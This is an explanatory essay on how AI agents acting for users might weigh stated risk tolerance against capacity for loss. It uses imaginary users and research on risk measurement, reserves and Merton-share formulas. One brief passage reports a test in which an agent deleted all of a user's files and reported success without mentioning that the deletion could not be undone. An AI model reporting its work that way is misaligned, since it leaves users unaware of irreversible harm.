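# Risk Tolerance and Capacity for Loss: How AI Agents Should Act When Users Accept More Than They Can Afford to Lose

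## Being willing to lose money and being able to

An AI agent acts for a user, for example by making trades, purchases or bookings, rather than only giving advice. Users can tell an agent how much risk they accept, but this may not match how much they could lose without serious harm. Three imaginary users show the mismatch in both directions.

Ana has $12,000 in savings, an irregular income and $2,500 a month of essential spending. Ben has $400,000 in savings and the same essential spending. Each tells an agent to put $10,000 into a speculative trade and says that losing all of it would be acceptable. Carla's finances are the same as Ben's, and she will not need most of the money for decades, but she says she accepts no risk at all.

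| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | $12,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Essential spending per month | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Stated attitude | accepts losing the whole $10,000 | accepts losing the whole $10,000 | accepts no risk |
| Months of spending in savings now | 4.8 | 160 | 160 |
| Months left after a loss of $10,000 | 0.8 | 156 | 156 |

Ana and Ben ask for the same trade in the same words. If it fails completely, Ben loses 2.5 percent of his savings and can still pay his bills for another thirteen years. Ana loses 83 percent of hers and, unless new income arrives in time, cannot pay next month's bills in full.

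Carla's problem is slower and easier to overlook. She can't really avoid all risk, because cash loses value to inflation. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, $400,000 that earns no interest for twenty years will buy what about $221,000 buys today. A single loss of $10,000 would hardly affect her, but an agent that takes her words literally may let her lose far more than that to inflation.

### Willingness, ability and their neighbors

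Risk tolerance is how much risk a person is willing to take, as stated or as shown in choices. Capacity for loss is how much a person could lose without serious harm to their standard of living, health or essential plans. People in finance often use "risk tolerance" for both, among other things. In *Financial Risk Tolerance*, a review for the research foundation of the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, Grable (2017) insists that the terms are not interchangeable. Grable uses "risk tolerance" for the willingness to do something whose outcome may be negative, and "risk capacity" for an objective evaluation of a person's financial ability to withstand a loss. The term "capacity for loss" is common in Britain, where the Financial Services Authority's *Assessing suitability* (2011) defined it as the customer's ability to absorb falls in the value of an investment.

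The ability to lose money is objective because it depends on circumstances. Klement (2018), in *Risk Profiling and Tolerance*, lists these as the investment horizon, the need for ready money, income, wealth and taxes, and describes the result as relatively immune to psychological distortion. Ana may grow bolder after a good week in the market, but her savings still cover 4.8 months. The foreword to Klement's volume describes clients much like Carla, who have plenty of assets relative to future claims on those assets but very little risk tolerance, because of past experience, temperament or intimidation by the markets.

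Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, imagine Nate and Kate, who both value a meal at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a meal at a mediocre one. The fashionable restaurant takes no reservations, and both put their chance of a table there at about 50 percent, while a table at the mediocre one is certain. Nate tries his luck and Kate does not. They agree about the values and the odds, so they differ only in their attitude to risk. If we add that Kate has diabetes and has to eat by eight, a failed gamble would be worse for her than for Nate, however bold she feels, because she has less capacity for loss. Risk tolerance determines how much weight a person gives to a bad outcome, while capacity for loss affects how bad that outcome would be.

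An adviser therefore needs to know both how willing a client is to lose money and how able. Suitability is the legal requirement that financial advice or discretionary management fit the client's aims, finances and knowledge. *One Size Fits None* (2026) concludes from this that advice can match a client's stated preference and still be unsuitable. In *New Vistas in Risk Profiling*, Davies (2017) argues that the industry puts too much effort into spuriously precise measures of tolerance and far too little into assessing the ability to bear losses, which in many cases matters more.

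Three other things get mixed up with this pair, and each can make Ana's instruction look more reasonable than it is.

Grable calls the risk that a goal requires "risk need." Suppose Ana owes $24,000 at the end of the year. To pay from savings alone, she would have to double her money, and no safe asset will do that for her. Her risk need is very high, but she can't necessarily afford to lose the money. People with the least to spare often have the widest gap between what they own and what they must pay, so those who need the most risk are often the least able to afford it. Davies accordingly warns against choosing investments based on the return a client "requires." The client's circumstances should determine what return is reasonable to expect. Ben's savings may already cover all his goals, in which case he needs no risk, though he can afford plenty.

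A person's willingness to take a risk also depends on how large they believe it is. If Ana says she can accept losing everything, but thinks the trade has a 1 percent chance of total loss when the real chance is 40 percent, she has accepted a much smaller risk than the one she would be taking. Telling her the real figure may change her mind. If it does not, she is willing to take the actual risk, but that does not change whether she can afford the loss.

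The last is competence to decide, which doctors and lawyers call decision-making capacity. Despite the shared word, it is unrelated to capacity for loss. Ana may understand the trade perfectly, weigh it calmly and reach a settled decision. She then has full decision-making capacity, even though a failed trade would leave her with only 0.8 months of spending. A wealthy man with advanced dementia could afford the loss but lacks the capacity to decide on it. Much of the difficulty arises because showing that Ana cannot afford a loss does not show that she is unfit to choose it.

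### Why acting differs from advising

All of this was already true of human advisers and of chatbots that answer questions about money, but an agent may also be able to make the trade itself. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) distinguishes four levels of authority that an institution can give the same AI model: to assist, to recommend, to act with approval and to act autonomously. In Ana's case, a system that assists would tell her what the asset is and how its price has moved. One that recommends would advise for or against the trade. One that acts with approval would prepare the order and wait for her to approve it. One that acts autonomously could spend the $10,000 before she knew about the trade.

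As long as the system only assists or recommends, a mistake about Ana's finances can't lose her money unless she acts on it. She may sleep on the advice, ask her sister, or never follow it. Clatterbuck and colleagues write that chatbots affect the world largely through the people who use them. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) call a chatbot's failure informational, because the user can read a bad answer and discard it, and an agent's failure operational, because something outside the conversation has already changed. They cite an HR agent that dismisses an employee when the user wanted only advice on managing poor performance, an example from Microsoft's AI Red Team's catalog of failures in agentic systems.

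Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 publicly available tools for agents and estimated their use from downloads. Tools that directly change something, for example by editing a file or sending a payment, rose from 27 percent of use in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. Most of this activity is software development, but Stein identifies financial transactions as an area where potentially high-stakes actions are growing fast.

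*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) is more reassuring. It examined nearly a million individual actions by agents on the company's public interface. A human seemed to have some part in 73 percent of them, and only 0.8 percent looked irreversible. But Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified each action separately, so the study could not track how actions combine over a longer run. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns against 5 percent, so they are still watching but step in after the work has begun. That is sensible for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but it may be too late for a trade, since Ana can sell what the agent bought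 only at whatever the price is by then.

Repetition matters as much as speed. Suppose Ana allows her agent to place orders that each carry a 2 percent chance of losing $2,500, a month of her essential spending. She might place one such order herself and think little of it. If the agent places fifty in a month and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one such loss is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64,

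and the chance of two or more is about 26 percent. Her instruction covers every one of these orders, and in that sense she accepted every one of these risks. She never considered their sum. (If the trades tend to fail together, as similar bets often do, bad months come less often but are worse.) Errors build up in a comparable way. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that when an agent makes an unverified assumption early in a task, its later steps rest on that assumption. An agent that once took Ana's $12,000 for spare money would size every later order accordingly. It would probably do so silently, leaving no moment at which anyone could have objected.

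Some agents do not pause even when the harm is obvious. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents hold back when they should, Google's Gemini 3 Flash followed an instruction to permanently delete every file and folder in a user's documents, then reported success without mentioning that the deletion could not be undone.

Developers can restore the human step. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask for confirmation before completing a purchase or sending an email, and to refuse gambling and account transfers, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Other products leave the choice to the customer. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, which describes a brokerage account for customers' own AI agents, warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has set it up that way. A confirmation step is good at catching mistakes such as the wrong product or an extra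 zero. It does much less to prevent Ana's trade, because she meant what she wrote and will say yes when asked.

Ana could place the order herself on her phone, and nobody would stop her, which counts in favor of doing as she asks. But an agent with access to her accounts and messages may have a good deal of information about her rent, which an order button lacks. Whoever designs the agent has to decide what it does with that information, even if the decision is to ignore it.

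### A resignation letter

The same problem arises outside markets. For example, a hospital technician might live in the United States on a visa sponsored by her employer and get her family's health insurance through her job. After a bad shift, she tells an agent to send her resignation tonight. She has no other job lined up, and she says she knows the risk and accepts it. The agent can use her email, so the letter leaves within seconds, and the hospital may accept it before she wakes. She could lose her insurance and perhaps her right to stay in the country, and neither loss is easily measured in months of spending. A colleague who is a citizen, with insurance through a spouse, could send the same letter in the same mood and lose a few months' pay, so the two differ in the same way as Ana and Ben.

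The letter also shows that an agent can infer little about a person's risk tolerance in one part of life from their risk tolerance in another. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) notes from earlier psychological research that a person may gamble with money but not with health, or the reverse. An agent that had learned the technician's risk tolerance from her stock trades would know very little about her attitude to losing her insurance.

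### What the agent has to settle

An agent that places Ana's trade as ordered practices deference, meaning that it acts on her attitude to risk rather than its own or an outside standard. An agent that refuses the trade, cuts it to $1,000, or buys something safer overrides her. Overriding her for her own good and without her consent is paternalism. The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, recognizes that a model can cause harm simply by following instructions, and describes such cases as a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm. Its examples are self-harm and violence. Ana's trade is lawful and ordinary, and Ben's identical one is harmless, so a list of forbidden actions will not separate them.

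The agent needs ways to judge how far it can trust a person's statement about the risk they accept, and to estimate how much they could lose and how large a reserve they must keep for essential spending and commitments. Financial advisers and doctors have already dealt with people like Ana, so the agent may be able to learn from how advisers combine willingness with ability and what doctors do when a competent patient chooses a dangerous course.

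Other questions are ethical. How far must a delegate respect a person's own attitude to risk, including one as cautious as Carla's? When, if ever, may it override someone who is willing, informed and insistent? The people who build and check these systems also face practical questions. What do current AI systems do when they have information about both a user's willingness to lose money and their ability to? How should an agent act when the two conflict? What test would show that it treats Ana, Ben and Carla differently for the right reasons?

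## How risk tolerance is measured and how far the answer can be trusted

Ana told her agent that losing the whole $10,000 would be acceptable. Psychologists and economists have long studied how much a statement like that reveals about a person. They ask many people standard questions, compare the answers with what the same people do, and ask again months or years later. Some of the measures are questionnaires in which people describe their own attitude to risk. Others are lottery tasks, in which people choose between gambles and the researcher infers their attitude from the choices.

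### The instruments

Financial planners often use the Grable and Lytton scale, a thirteen-item questionnaire from 1999. Each item offers two to four answers, each with a score that the client does not see. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) reproduces an item in which the client is on a television game show and can take one of four prizes. The last column below adds the expected payoff, the average over many plays.

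| Prize | Score | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 in cash | 1 | $1,000 |
| 50 percent chance of $5,000 | 2 | $2,500 |
| 25 percent chance of $10,000 | 3 | $2,500 |
| 5 percent chance of $100,000 | 4 | $5,000 |

The adviser adds up the thirteen scores. A total of 18 or less means low risk tolerance, 19 to 22 below average, 23 to 28 average, 29 to 32 above average, and 33 or more high. The sample item has two weaknesses for judging someone like Ana. The riskiest prize is also worth the most on average, so a client may choose it for that reason rather than from a taste for risk. Contestants also can't lose money they already own, so the item doesn't test whether a client would risk their own money, as Ana proposes to do.

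A much shorter instrument uses a single self-rating as the score. The economist Thomas Dohmen and colleagues had about 22,000 Germans rate their willingness to take risks from 0 (completely unwilling) to 10 (completely willing). Researchers also use versions for specific areas, such as health, driving or money.

Interviewers for the US Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances ask people how much financial risk they will take when they save or invest. The possible answers are substantial risks for substantial returns, above-average risks for above-average returns, average risks for average returns, and no financial risk. Because the first three answers pair each risk with a matching return, the choice also depends on whether a person believes that higher risk brings higher returns.

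The best-known lottery task comes from the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, who published it in 2002. A person works down ten rows and in each chooses between a safer Option A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier Option B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. Within a row, both options have the same chance of paying their higher prize. That chance is 10 percent in row one and rises by 10 points a row until it reaches 100 percent. Six of the ten rows show the pattern:

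| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | $0.83 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | $0.16 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | −$0.18 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | −$0.51 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | −$0.85 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | −$1.85 |

If p is the chance of the higher prize, Option A pays 1.60 + 0.40p on average and Option B pays 0.10 + 3.75p. These averages are equal when p is about 0.45, so a person who cares only about the average takes A in the first four rows and switches to B in row five. Someone who waits until row seven to switch gives up 51 cents of expected payoff in row six for more certainty, but will not give up 85 cents in row seven. In row ten both prizes are certain, so anyone who still takes A has probably misunderstood the task. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that across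 Holt and Laury's conditions, 56 to 81 percent of people were risk averse, 13 to 29 percent neutral and 6 to 15 percent risk loving.

Economists often convert the row where a person switches into a coefficient of risk aversion, r. They assume that an amount x is worth x^(1−r)/(1−r) to the person, or log x if r is 1. An r of 0 means indifference to risk, and a higher r means more caution. A switch in row seven puts r between about 0.41 and 0.68.

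Hypothetical income gambles raise the stakes to a person's lifetime income. *Health orientation and individual tendencies*, a study of people who buy genetic tests in Italy, reproduces one from the US Health and Retirement Study. Respondents imagine that they are their family's only earner and have a good job that guarantees their present income for life. They can move to an equally good job with a 50–50 chance of doubling that income and a 50–50 chance of cutting it by a third. If they accept, the interviewer raises the possible cut to a half. By the formula above, a person who refuses the first offer has an r above 2, one who accepts only the first has an r between 1 and 2, and one who accepts both has an r below 1.

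These numbers don't fit well with the lottery results. If r were the same for pocket money and for income, everyone who switched in row seven would also stake half their income for life on a coin toss, which is hard to believe. Answers to the income gamble also reflect some of people's capacity for loss, not only their risk tolerance. Losing a third of her income could mean Ana misses the rent, while Ben could draw on his savings for years, so they might answer differently even if they were equally tolerant of risk.

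### Whether the methods agree

If all these instruments measured the same trait, people who scored as risk-tolerant on one would tend to do so on the others. According to *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025), the usual rule of thumb is that two measures of the same thing should correlate at 0.5 or more.

Different measures of risk tolerance agree poorly with one another. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, had 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin spend a day completing 39 measures of risk taking. The average correlation between questionnaire measures and lottery-style tasks was 0.06. It was 0.08 among the tasks and 0.20 among the questionnaires. When the researchers ranked everyone from boldest to most cautious on each task, a person's average rank was almost what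 random ranking would produce.

Pedroni and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's choices differ between measures of risk tolerance because people misread the tasks or answer carelessly. Choices still varied substantially across six methods after the researchers allowed for measurement error and skill with numbers. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data from 358 measures and more than 579,000 respondents. The average correlation between measures was 0.17, and their reliability explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how well they agreed. More reliable tasks might therefore still give different results.

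People may simply want different things in different situations. Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, gave 198 students four common tasks with real money at stake. A student's choices implied the same level of risk aversion in fewer than half of the comparisons between tasks, and the overall spread was close to what random choices would produce. But the students also rated how risky their choice had been after each task, and their ratings tracked the risks they had actually taken. An agent that sees Ana play safe in one setting and gamble in another should not conclude that she is confused.

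### Whether the answers predict behavior

Dohmen and colleagues found that the 0 to 10 rating predicted choices in experiments with real payoffs and correlated with smoking, traffic offenses and choice of occupation. In *Farmers’ Risk Preferences in Rural China*, the survey answer also predicted choices in a lottery list, but the two methods agreed on whether a farmer was risk averse, risk neutral or risk loving for only about 48 percent of the farmers. These connections are real but weak. Frey and colleagues found that questionnaire measures had an average correlation of only 0.13 with how often people did risky things such as drinking or gambling. For the lottery-style tasks, the average correlation was 0.03.

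The connection with investments is also weak. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared answers in the Survey of Consumer Finances with what households owned. Other things being equal, households one level apart on the four-level question differed by 10.4 percentage points in the share of their financial assets held in equities. On the 0 to 10 rating in the 2022 survey, households one point apart differed by only 0.9 percentage points. For a typical set of households, equity shares ranged from 26 to 37 percent across that whole scale. Bakshi and colleagues note that households are slow to rearrange their investments. This may hide part of the connection.

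People also tend to be too bold when they answer questions about imaginary money. Holt and Laury had people choose between gambles, both hypothetically and for real payoffs. People were more cautious when the money was real, and raising the stakes made them more cautious still. When the choices were hypothetical, raising the stakes made little difference. If Ana's agent had asked her at sign-up how much she could bear to lose, it should have expected her to overstate the amount. Her instruction to trade is different, because she already has real money at stake when she gives it.

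### Asking the same people again

A risk questionnaire is of little use if the same person would answer it differently next month. Researchers check this with retest reliability, the correlation between people's answers to the same question on two occasions. A common standard is 0.8.

In 2009 the Survey of Consumer Finances reinterviewed households from its 2007 survey. Bakshi and colleagues kept the 3,712 households in which the same person had answered the four-level question both times, and found a retest correlation of 0.47. The correlation measures how well people kept their places relative to one another, but not how many changed their answers. Forty-one percent of households chose a different answer the second time, and 7.5 percent moved by two levels or more.

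The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people may really have changed their minds. The Basel–Berlin study retested people six months after the first session, with no crisis in between. Among the 171 people whose ratings Bakshi and colleagues pooled, the financial version of the 0 to 10 question had a retest correlation of 0.57, which is better than 0.47 but still well below 0.8, and 36 percent of people changed their rating by two points or more.

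Lottery-style tasks are much less reliable than questions about willingness to take risks. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.25 for behavioral tasks and 0.61 for the questions. Their method separates random error from real change over time, so these figures are not simple retest correlations. Answers to questions about income gambles are also noisy. Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro (2008), cited by Bakshi and colleagues, estimated that response error causes more of the variation in answers than true risk tolerance does, which implies a reliability below one half.

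Some people's answers are less stable than others'. Among the households eligible for Bakshi and colleagues' study, 53 percent of those under 40 changed their answer, compared with 34 percent of those aged 60 and over. In the poorest third by net worth, 48 percent changed their answer, compared with 40 percent in the richest third. People with the least to spare, like Ana, are therefore somewhat more likely to answer differently the next time they are asked.

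It is harder to tell how much a crisis, or a personal gain or loss, changes the attitude itself. The average answer in the Survey of Consumer Finances barely moved across the crisis, from 1.72 to 1.83 on a scale of 1 to 4, so the 41 percent did not all turn cautious together. But an average can stay steady while some people become bolder and others more timid, and earlier studies cited by Bakshi and colleagues found that preferences shifted after 2008. Holt and Laury reviewed experiments on losses in 2014 and found no consistent pattern in how people respond to them. Choices also depend on what a person counts as the starting point. If Ana has just lost $2,000, she may see a new gamble as a chance to get back to even, though a week earlier she would have seen it only as a way to lose money.

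### Estimating the attitude behind an answer

Psychologists have a standard way to allow for this noise, which goes back to Truman Kelley in the 1920s. Write a person's answer as x = t + e, where t is the attitude that lasts and e is error, due perhaps to mood, haste or a misreading of the question. Reliability, ρ, is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people:

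ρ = var(t) / var(x).

Nobody can observe t directly, but a retest can still be used to estimate ρ. If the errors on the two occasions have equal variance and are unrelated to each other and to t, the two answers share only t, so their covariance is var(t) and their correlation is ρ. On these assumptions, a retest correlation of 0.47 means that a little under half of the variation in answers comes from lasting differences between people and the rest from error.

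An agent usually knows other things about a user too, such as age, education, income and wealth. Let m be the answer that these facts would lead one to predict, and let R² be the share of the variation in answers that they explain. A sensible estimate of the attitude starts from m and moves part of the way toward what the person said:

estimate = m + λ(x − m).

The weight λ depends on what the gap between answer and prediction consists of. Part of the gap, t − m, is a real difference between this person and others in similar circumstances, and the remainder is error. The best weight is the share of the gap's variation that is real:

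λ = var(t − m) / var(x − m).

If the error has nothing to do with the facts, m is the best prediction of the attitude as well as of the answer, and what it leaves over is uncorrelated with it. So var(t − m) = var(t) − var(m), and in the same way var(x − m) = var(x) − var(m). Dividing everything by var(x) gives

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²).

Bakshi and colleagues found that the facts explain 21 percent of the variation in answers to the four-level question. With a reliability of 0.47,

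λ = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.26 / 0.79 ≈ 0.33.

The weight is lower than the reliability because the facts already account for some of the real differences between people, so error makes up a larger share of the differences that remain. If the facts are uninformative, R² is zero and the weight is 0.47.

Suppose people with Ben's and Carla's finances give an average answer of 2, where 1 means no risk and 4 means substantial risk. Carla answers 1, so the formula puts her attitude at 2 − 0.33 = 1.67. Ben answers 4, so it puts his at 2 + 0.33 × 2 = 2.66. The formula moves both answers about two-thirds of the way to the average.

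How far they should move depends on the reliability, which is uncertain. If some people really changed their minds between 2007 and 2009, then 0.47 is too low. A reliability of 0.57 would raise the weight to about 0.46, and 0.8 would raise it to about 0.75. Treating the four answers as rough bands on a continuous scale, rather than as evenly spaced numbers, gives 0.40. The data are not precise enough to justify writing 0.33 into an agent as a constant.

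### What noise justifies

A single answer is noisy, so an agent has good reason to ask again before it does anything large. Averaging several answers partly cancels their errors. If k questions measure the same attitude and each has reliability ρ, their average has a reliability of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). Three questions at 0.47 would reach 1.41 / 1.94, or about 0.73. This is the main argument for long questionnaires like Grable and Lytton's, and Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures with several items were considerably more reliable than single questions. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports a six-month retest reliability of 0.85 for a general factor that Frey and colleagues extracted from all 39 of their measures, but no user will spend a day answering questions before placing a trade. Repeating the identical question a minute later adds little,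 since people remember what they said and are likely to repeat any misreading. Asking on another day or in different words would be better.

Even though answers are noisy, the formula's result shouldn't be treated as what a particular person wants, because the formula minimizes the average error over many people. Suppose two clients both refuse all risk, one because she has felt that way all her life and the other because he clicked the wrong box. The formula assigns them the same attitude, which is too bold for her and may still be too timid for him. A single answer isn't enough to tell them apart. Bakshi and colleagues, who built an audit of AI financial advice on these retests, observe that moving the answer overrides a client whose caution is real and corrects one whose answer was a slip. Likewise, if Ben really does enjoy risk, an agent that always moves his answer toward the average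 will misjudge him every time.

The formula uses wealth and income only to predict what people in similar circumstances *say*, but including them can also make it look like a check on what someone can afford. If many people with $12,000 in savings said they would take substantial risks, the formula would raise its estimate of Ana's risk tolerance even though her savings hadn't changed.

### Stated, revealed and considered preferences

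An agent can learn about a user from what they say or do. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which best explain people's behavior. They also describe a third kind, deep preferences, which would best satisfy a person's deeper values and commitments.

Revealed preferences, such as those in Ana's trading history, avoid the errors that come from her memory or her wish to make a good impression. Her past trades are also the same kind of action as the one she now wants. But her choices depend on her opportunities and habits as well as her taste for risk. Bagaïni and colleagues describe the same problem in measures of how often people take risks: owning a car gives a person more opportunity to drive dangerously, and heavy drinking may reflect addiction more than taste. Ana may never have staked more than $200 because she is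 cautious or because she was short of money. If she has traded wildly every weekend for a year, she may love risk or have a habit that she would like to break. An agent that copies her behavior cannot distinguish between these explanations, and would reinforce the habit if she has one.

Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that actual behavior is better evidence of risk tolerance than hypothetical choices, and that general self-reports are more reliable than preferences among lotteries. They therefore suggest using the 0 to 10 rating to sort people into five broad classes, then adjusting separately for each area of life based on the person's behavior and feedback in that area. An AI travel agent would get someone who answers 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, and someone who answers 9 or 10 one hour before. The rating is so noisy that it probably can't support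 more than five classes. Even with five, a person near a boundary would often land in a different class on another day, which matters much more when $10,000 is at stake than when the agent is choosing an airport arrival time.

Clatterbuck and colleagues set deep preferences aside as the hardest to elicit, and an agent that claims to know Ana's deeper values better than she does may only be substituting its own. A more modest aim is to find her considered preference, which is what she would choose once she understood the facts and had time to think. To get closer to that, an agent can tell her the real chance of a total loss and how long her remaining savings would then last, and ask her again the next day. Her reply would still be a stated preference, with the usual measurement error. But if she gives the same answer after seeing both figures and sleeping on them, that error is no longer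 a good reason to doubt that she means it.

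## How capacity for loss is estimated

Even if Ana is sure she wants the trade, her agent has to work out what losing $10,000 would do to her. That depends on what she owns, what she must pay, who relies on her and how quickly she could earn the money back.

### Months of spending left after the worst case

The simplest estimate is how long a person could pay their bills if the investment failed completely and their job ended. Let L be the savings they can reach within days, D the debts due soon, X the largest possible loss, E their essential monthly spending, and Y the monthly income that would continue without the job, such as a partner's pay. Then

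months left = (L − D − X) / (E − Y).

Turned around, the formula gives the largest loss that still leaves m months of spending:

X = L − D − m(E − Y).

Ana could lose $4,500 and keep three months of spending. Six months would take $15,000, which is more than she has, so by that standard she can't afford to lose anything. Ben could lose $385,000 and still have six months left. Small changes in Ana's circumstances move her result a long way:

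| Ana's circumstances | Months left after losing $10,000 | Most she can lose and keep three months |
|---|---|---|
| No debts, no other income | 0.8 | $4,500 |
| Owes $3,000, due now | −0.4 | $1,500 |
| A partner's pay covers $1,500 a month | 2.0 | $9,000 |
| Childcare adds $1,083 a month | 0.6 | $1,251 |

The childcare figure is the median among American parents who pay for care, according to the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026).

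X equals the amount Ana invests if she uses only her own money, but it can be larger if she borrows, because she can then lose more than she put in. L should exclude a house or pension that she could not turn into cash before the rent is due.

The formula also assumes that nothing else goes wrong. In the Federal Reserve's survey, 59 percent of adults had at least one major unexpected expense in the previous year, most often a vehicle repair or replacement, and the median cost of the most common kinds was between $1,000 and $1,999. Good insurance reduces some of these bills, and a secure job reduces the number of months of expenses a person needs to keep in reserve. Among self-employed adults, 22 percent had struggled to pay bills in the past year because their income varied, compared with 10 percent of people who worked for someone else. Ana's irregular income is therefore a reason to choose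 a larger m.

A loss does less harm if the person can replace the money. If Ana can put aside $200 a month, replacing $10,000 takes her 50 months. She might shorten that by working more. *Labor Supply Flexibility and Portfolio Choice in a Life-Cycle Model* (Bodie, Merton and Samuelson, 1992) showed that people who can vary how much they work, or when they retire, can take greater investment risks. But extra work isn't always available when someone needs it. Among American adults who had struggled with bills in the previous month, only 12 percent had raised their income by such means as overtime or a second job. Retirees usually find it even harder to replace losses. The CFA Institute's *Your Client’s Biggest Asset Isn’t in Their Portfolio* (2026) points out that a market fall in the first year of withdrawals does largely irreversible damage, unlike the same fall fifteen years later.

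### Merton's share

Ben could lose $385,000 and still pay his bills for six months, but that doesn't mean he should risk that much. In 1969 the economist Robert Merton worked out a rule for what share of their wealth an investor should hold in a risky asset. *Merton Share Derivations* (2024), from Elm Wealth, an investment firm that uses the rule, derives it in several ways.

Suppose a person puts a share k of their wealth into an asset whose expected return exceeds the safe rate by μ and whose returns have a standard deviation, or volatility, of σ. The investment adds kμ to their expected return and gives their wealth a variance of k²σ². For someone with the coefficient of risk aversion r from the lottery tasks, bearing that variance is about as bad as giving up ½rk²σ² of return. The net benefit is kμ − ½rk²σ², which is greatest when

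k = μ / (rσ²).

With an expected excess return of 4 percent, a risk aversion (r) of 3 and a volatility of 18 percent, k is 0.04 / (3 × 0.18²), or about 41 percent. Elm Wealth (2017) works the same example with a volatility of 16 percent and gets 52 percent, so a 2-point difference in volatility changes k by 11 points. Risk aversion matters even more. At 18 percent volatility, an r of 2 gives 62 percent and an r of 5 gives 25 percent. Few people know whether they would be indifferent to a coin toss that either raised their wealth by 40 percent or cut it by 20 percent, which is how Elm Wealth (2026) explains an r of 2.5.

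At 41 percent, Ana would invest about $4,900 and Ben about $165,000. The formula gives them the same share because it has no term for rent. Elm Wealth lists "no subsistence spending" and "no earned income" among its assumptions, and both matter a lot in Ana's case.

### Setting the reserve aside first

Merton dealt with essential spending in a paper of 1971. Frøseth (2026), in *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework*, sets out the result: the investor first puts aside enough to pay for necessities, then applies the ordinary share to whatever remains. If W is the person's savings and F the reserve, then

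amount at risk = k(W − F), or nothing if W is below F.

*Optimal life-cycle consumption and investment decisions under age-dependent risk preferences* (2019) derives the same kind of rule for an investor whose final wealth must not fall below a fixed floor.

If the reserve is six months of essential spending, or $15,000, Ana's savings are below it, so she has nothing to risk. Ben has $385,000 above it, and 41 percent of that is about $158,000. Because k is less than 1, his reserve would be untouched even if he lost all of it. Carla has the same W and F as Ben, so the same money is available to her. If she accepts no risk, her r is so high that k is close to zero.

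This version also explains why people with little to spare can seem much more cautious than they are. Someone with $20,000 in savings, the same reserve and an r of 3 would invest about $2,060, or 10 percent of her savings. An observer who didn't know about the reserve would infer an r of 12 from that choice.

Ben's $158,000 is meant for something like a broad stock fund, which rarely loses most of its value in a year. Suppose his speculative trade has a 40 percent chance of losing everything and otherwise pays just enough to bring its average return to 4 percent. Its volatility is then about 85 percent, and the formula gives a limit of only about $7,000 at an r of 3, or about $21,000 at an r of 1, which may suit Ben better. If the trade loses money on average, the limit is zero at any level of risk aversion, though Ben could still afford to make it for fun.

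The six-month reserve is a rule of thumb, and it requires much less than the theory does. In Frøseth's version, safe returns on the reserve must cover necessities forever. Ben spends $30,000 a year on essentials, so at a safe return of 2 percent he would need $1.5 million and could not afford any risk. A six-month reserve makes sense only if he keeps earning.

### Future earnings and risks already carried

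For most working people, future pay is worth far more than their savings. Choi, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Practical Finance*, treat it as an asset. If H is the present value of future earnings and those earnings are safe, a person should have k(W + H) in stocks, which is a share of their savings equal to

k(1 + H/W).

Future pay is uncertain, so Choi and colleagues solved the full problem by computer for 5,103 combinations of income, risk aversion and market conditions. They then looked for discount rates on future pay that would make the simple formula match those solutions. Following the formula with these rates leaves a person worse off than the full solution by the equivalent of 0.06 percent of lifetime consumption on average, compared with 2 percent for the popular rule of holding 100 minus one's age as the percentage in stocks.

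Suppose Ana averages $2,700 a month and will work for another thirty years. Even at a discount rate of 10 percent, her future pay is worth about $305,000. Forty-one percent of her future pay and savings combined is about $131,000, almost eleven times her savings. Since she can't invest more than she owns, the formula implies putting all $12,000 in stocks, while the reserve model implies investing none of it.

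As people grow richer, the share of their savings they can put at risk rises under the fixed-reserve method but falls under the future-earnings method, because savings become a larger part of everything they have. Investment Officer, a trade publication, describes a couple for whom the future-earnings formula gives 53 percent in stocks once they have $800,000 invested, and a much higher share when they have less.

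The models conflict because they rest on different assumptions about a bad month. Choi and colleagues' investor can't borrow and faces swings in pay, but has no fixed rent and can always cut spending. Ana has to find $2,500. Even if we count only the $200 a month she has left after essentials, her future pay is worth about $23,000 and the formula still gives an allocation of 100% stocks. But she can't use that future money to pay next month's rent. Thirty years of earnings can make up for a loss in her pension, so they are a good reason to hold stocks there, but not to gamble with the money that covers her between paychecks. An agent should therefore fill the reserve first and count future earnings only when deciding how to invest the rest.

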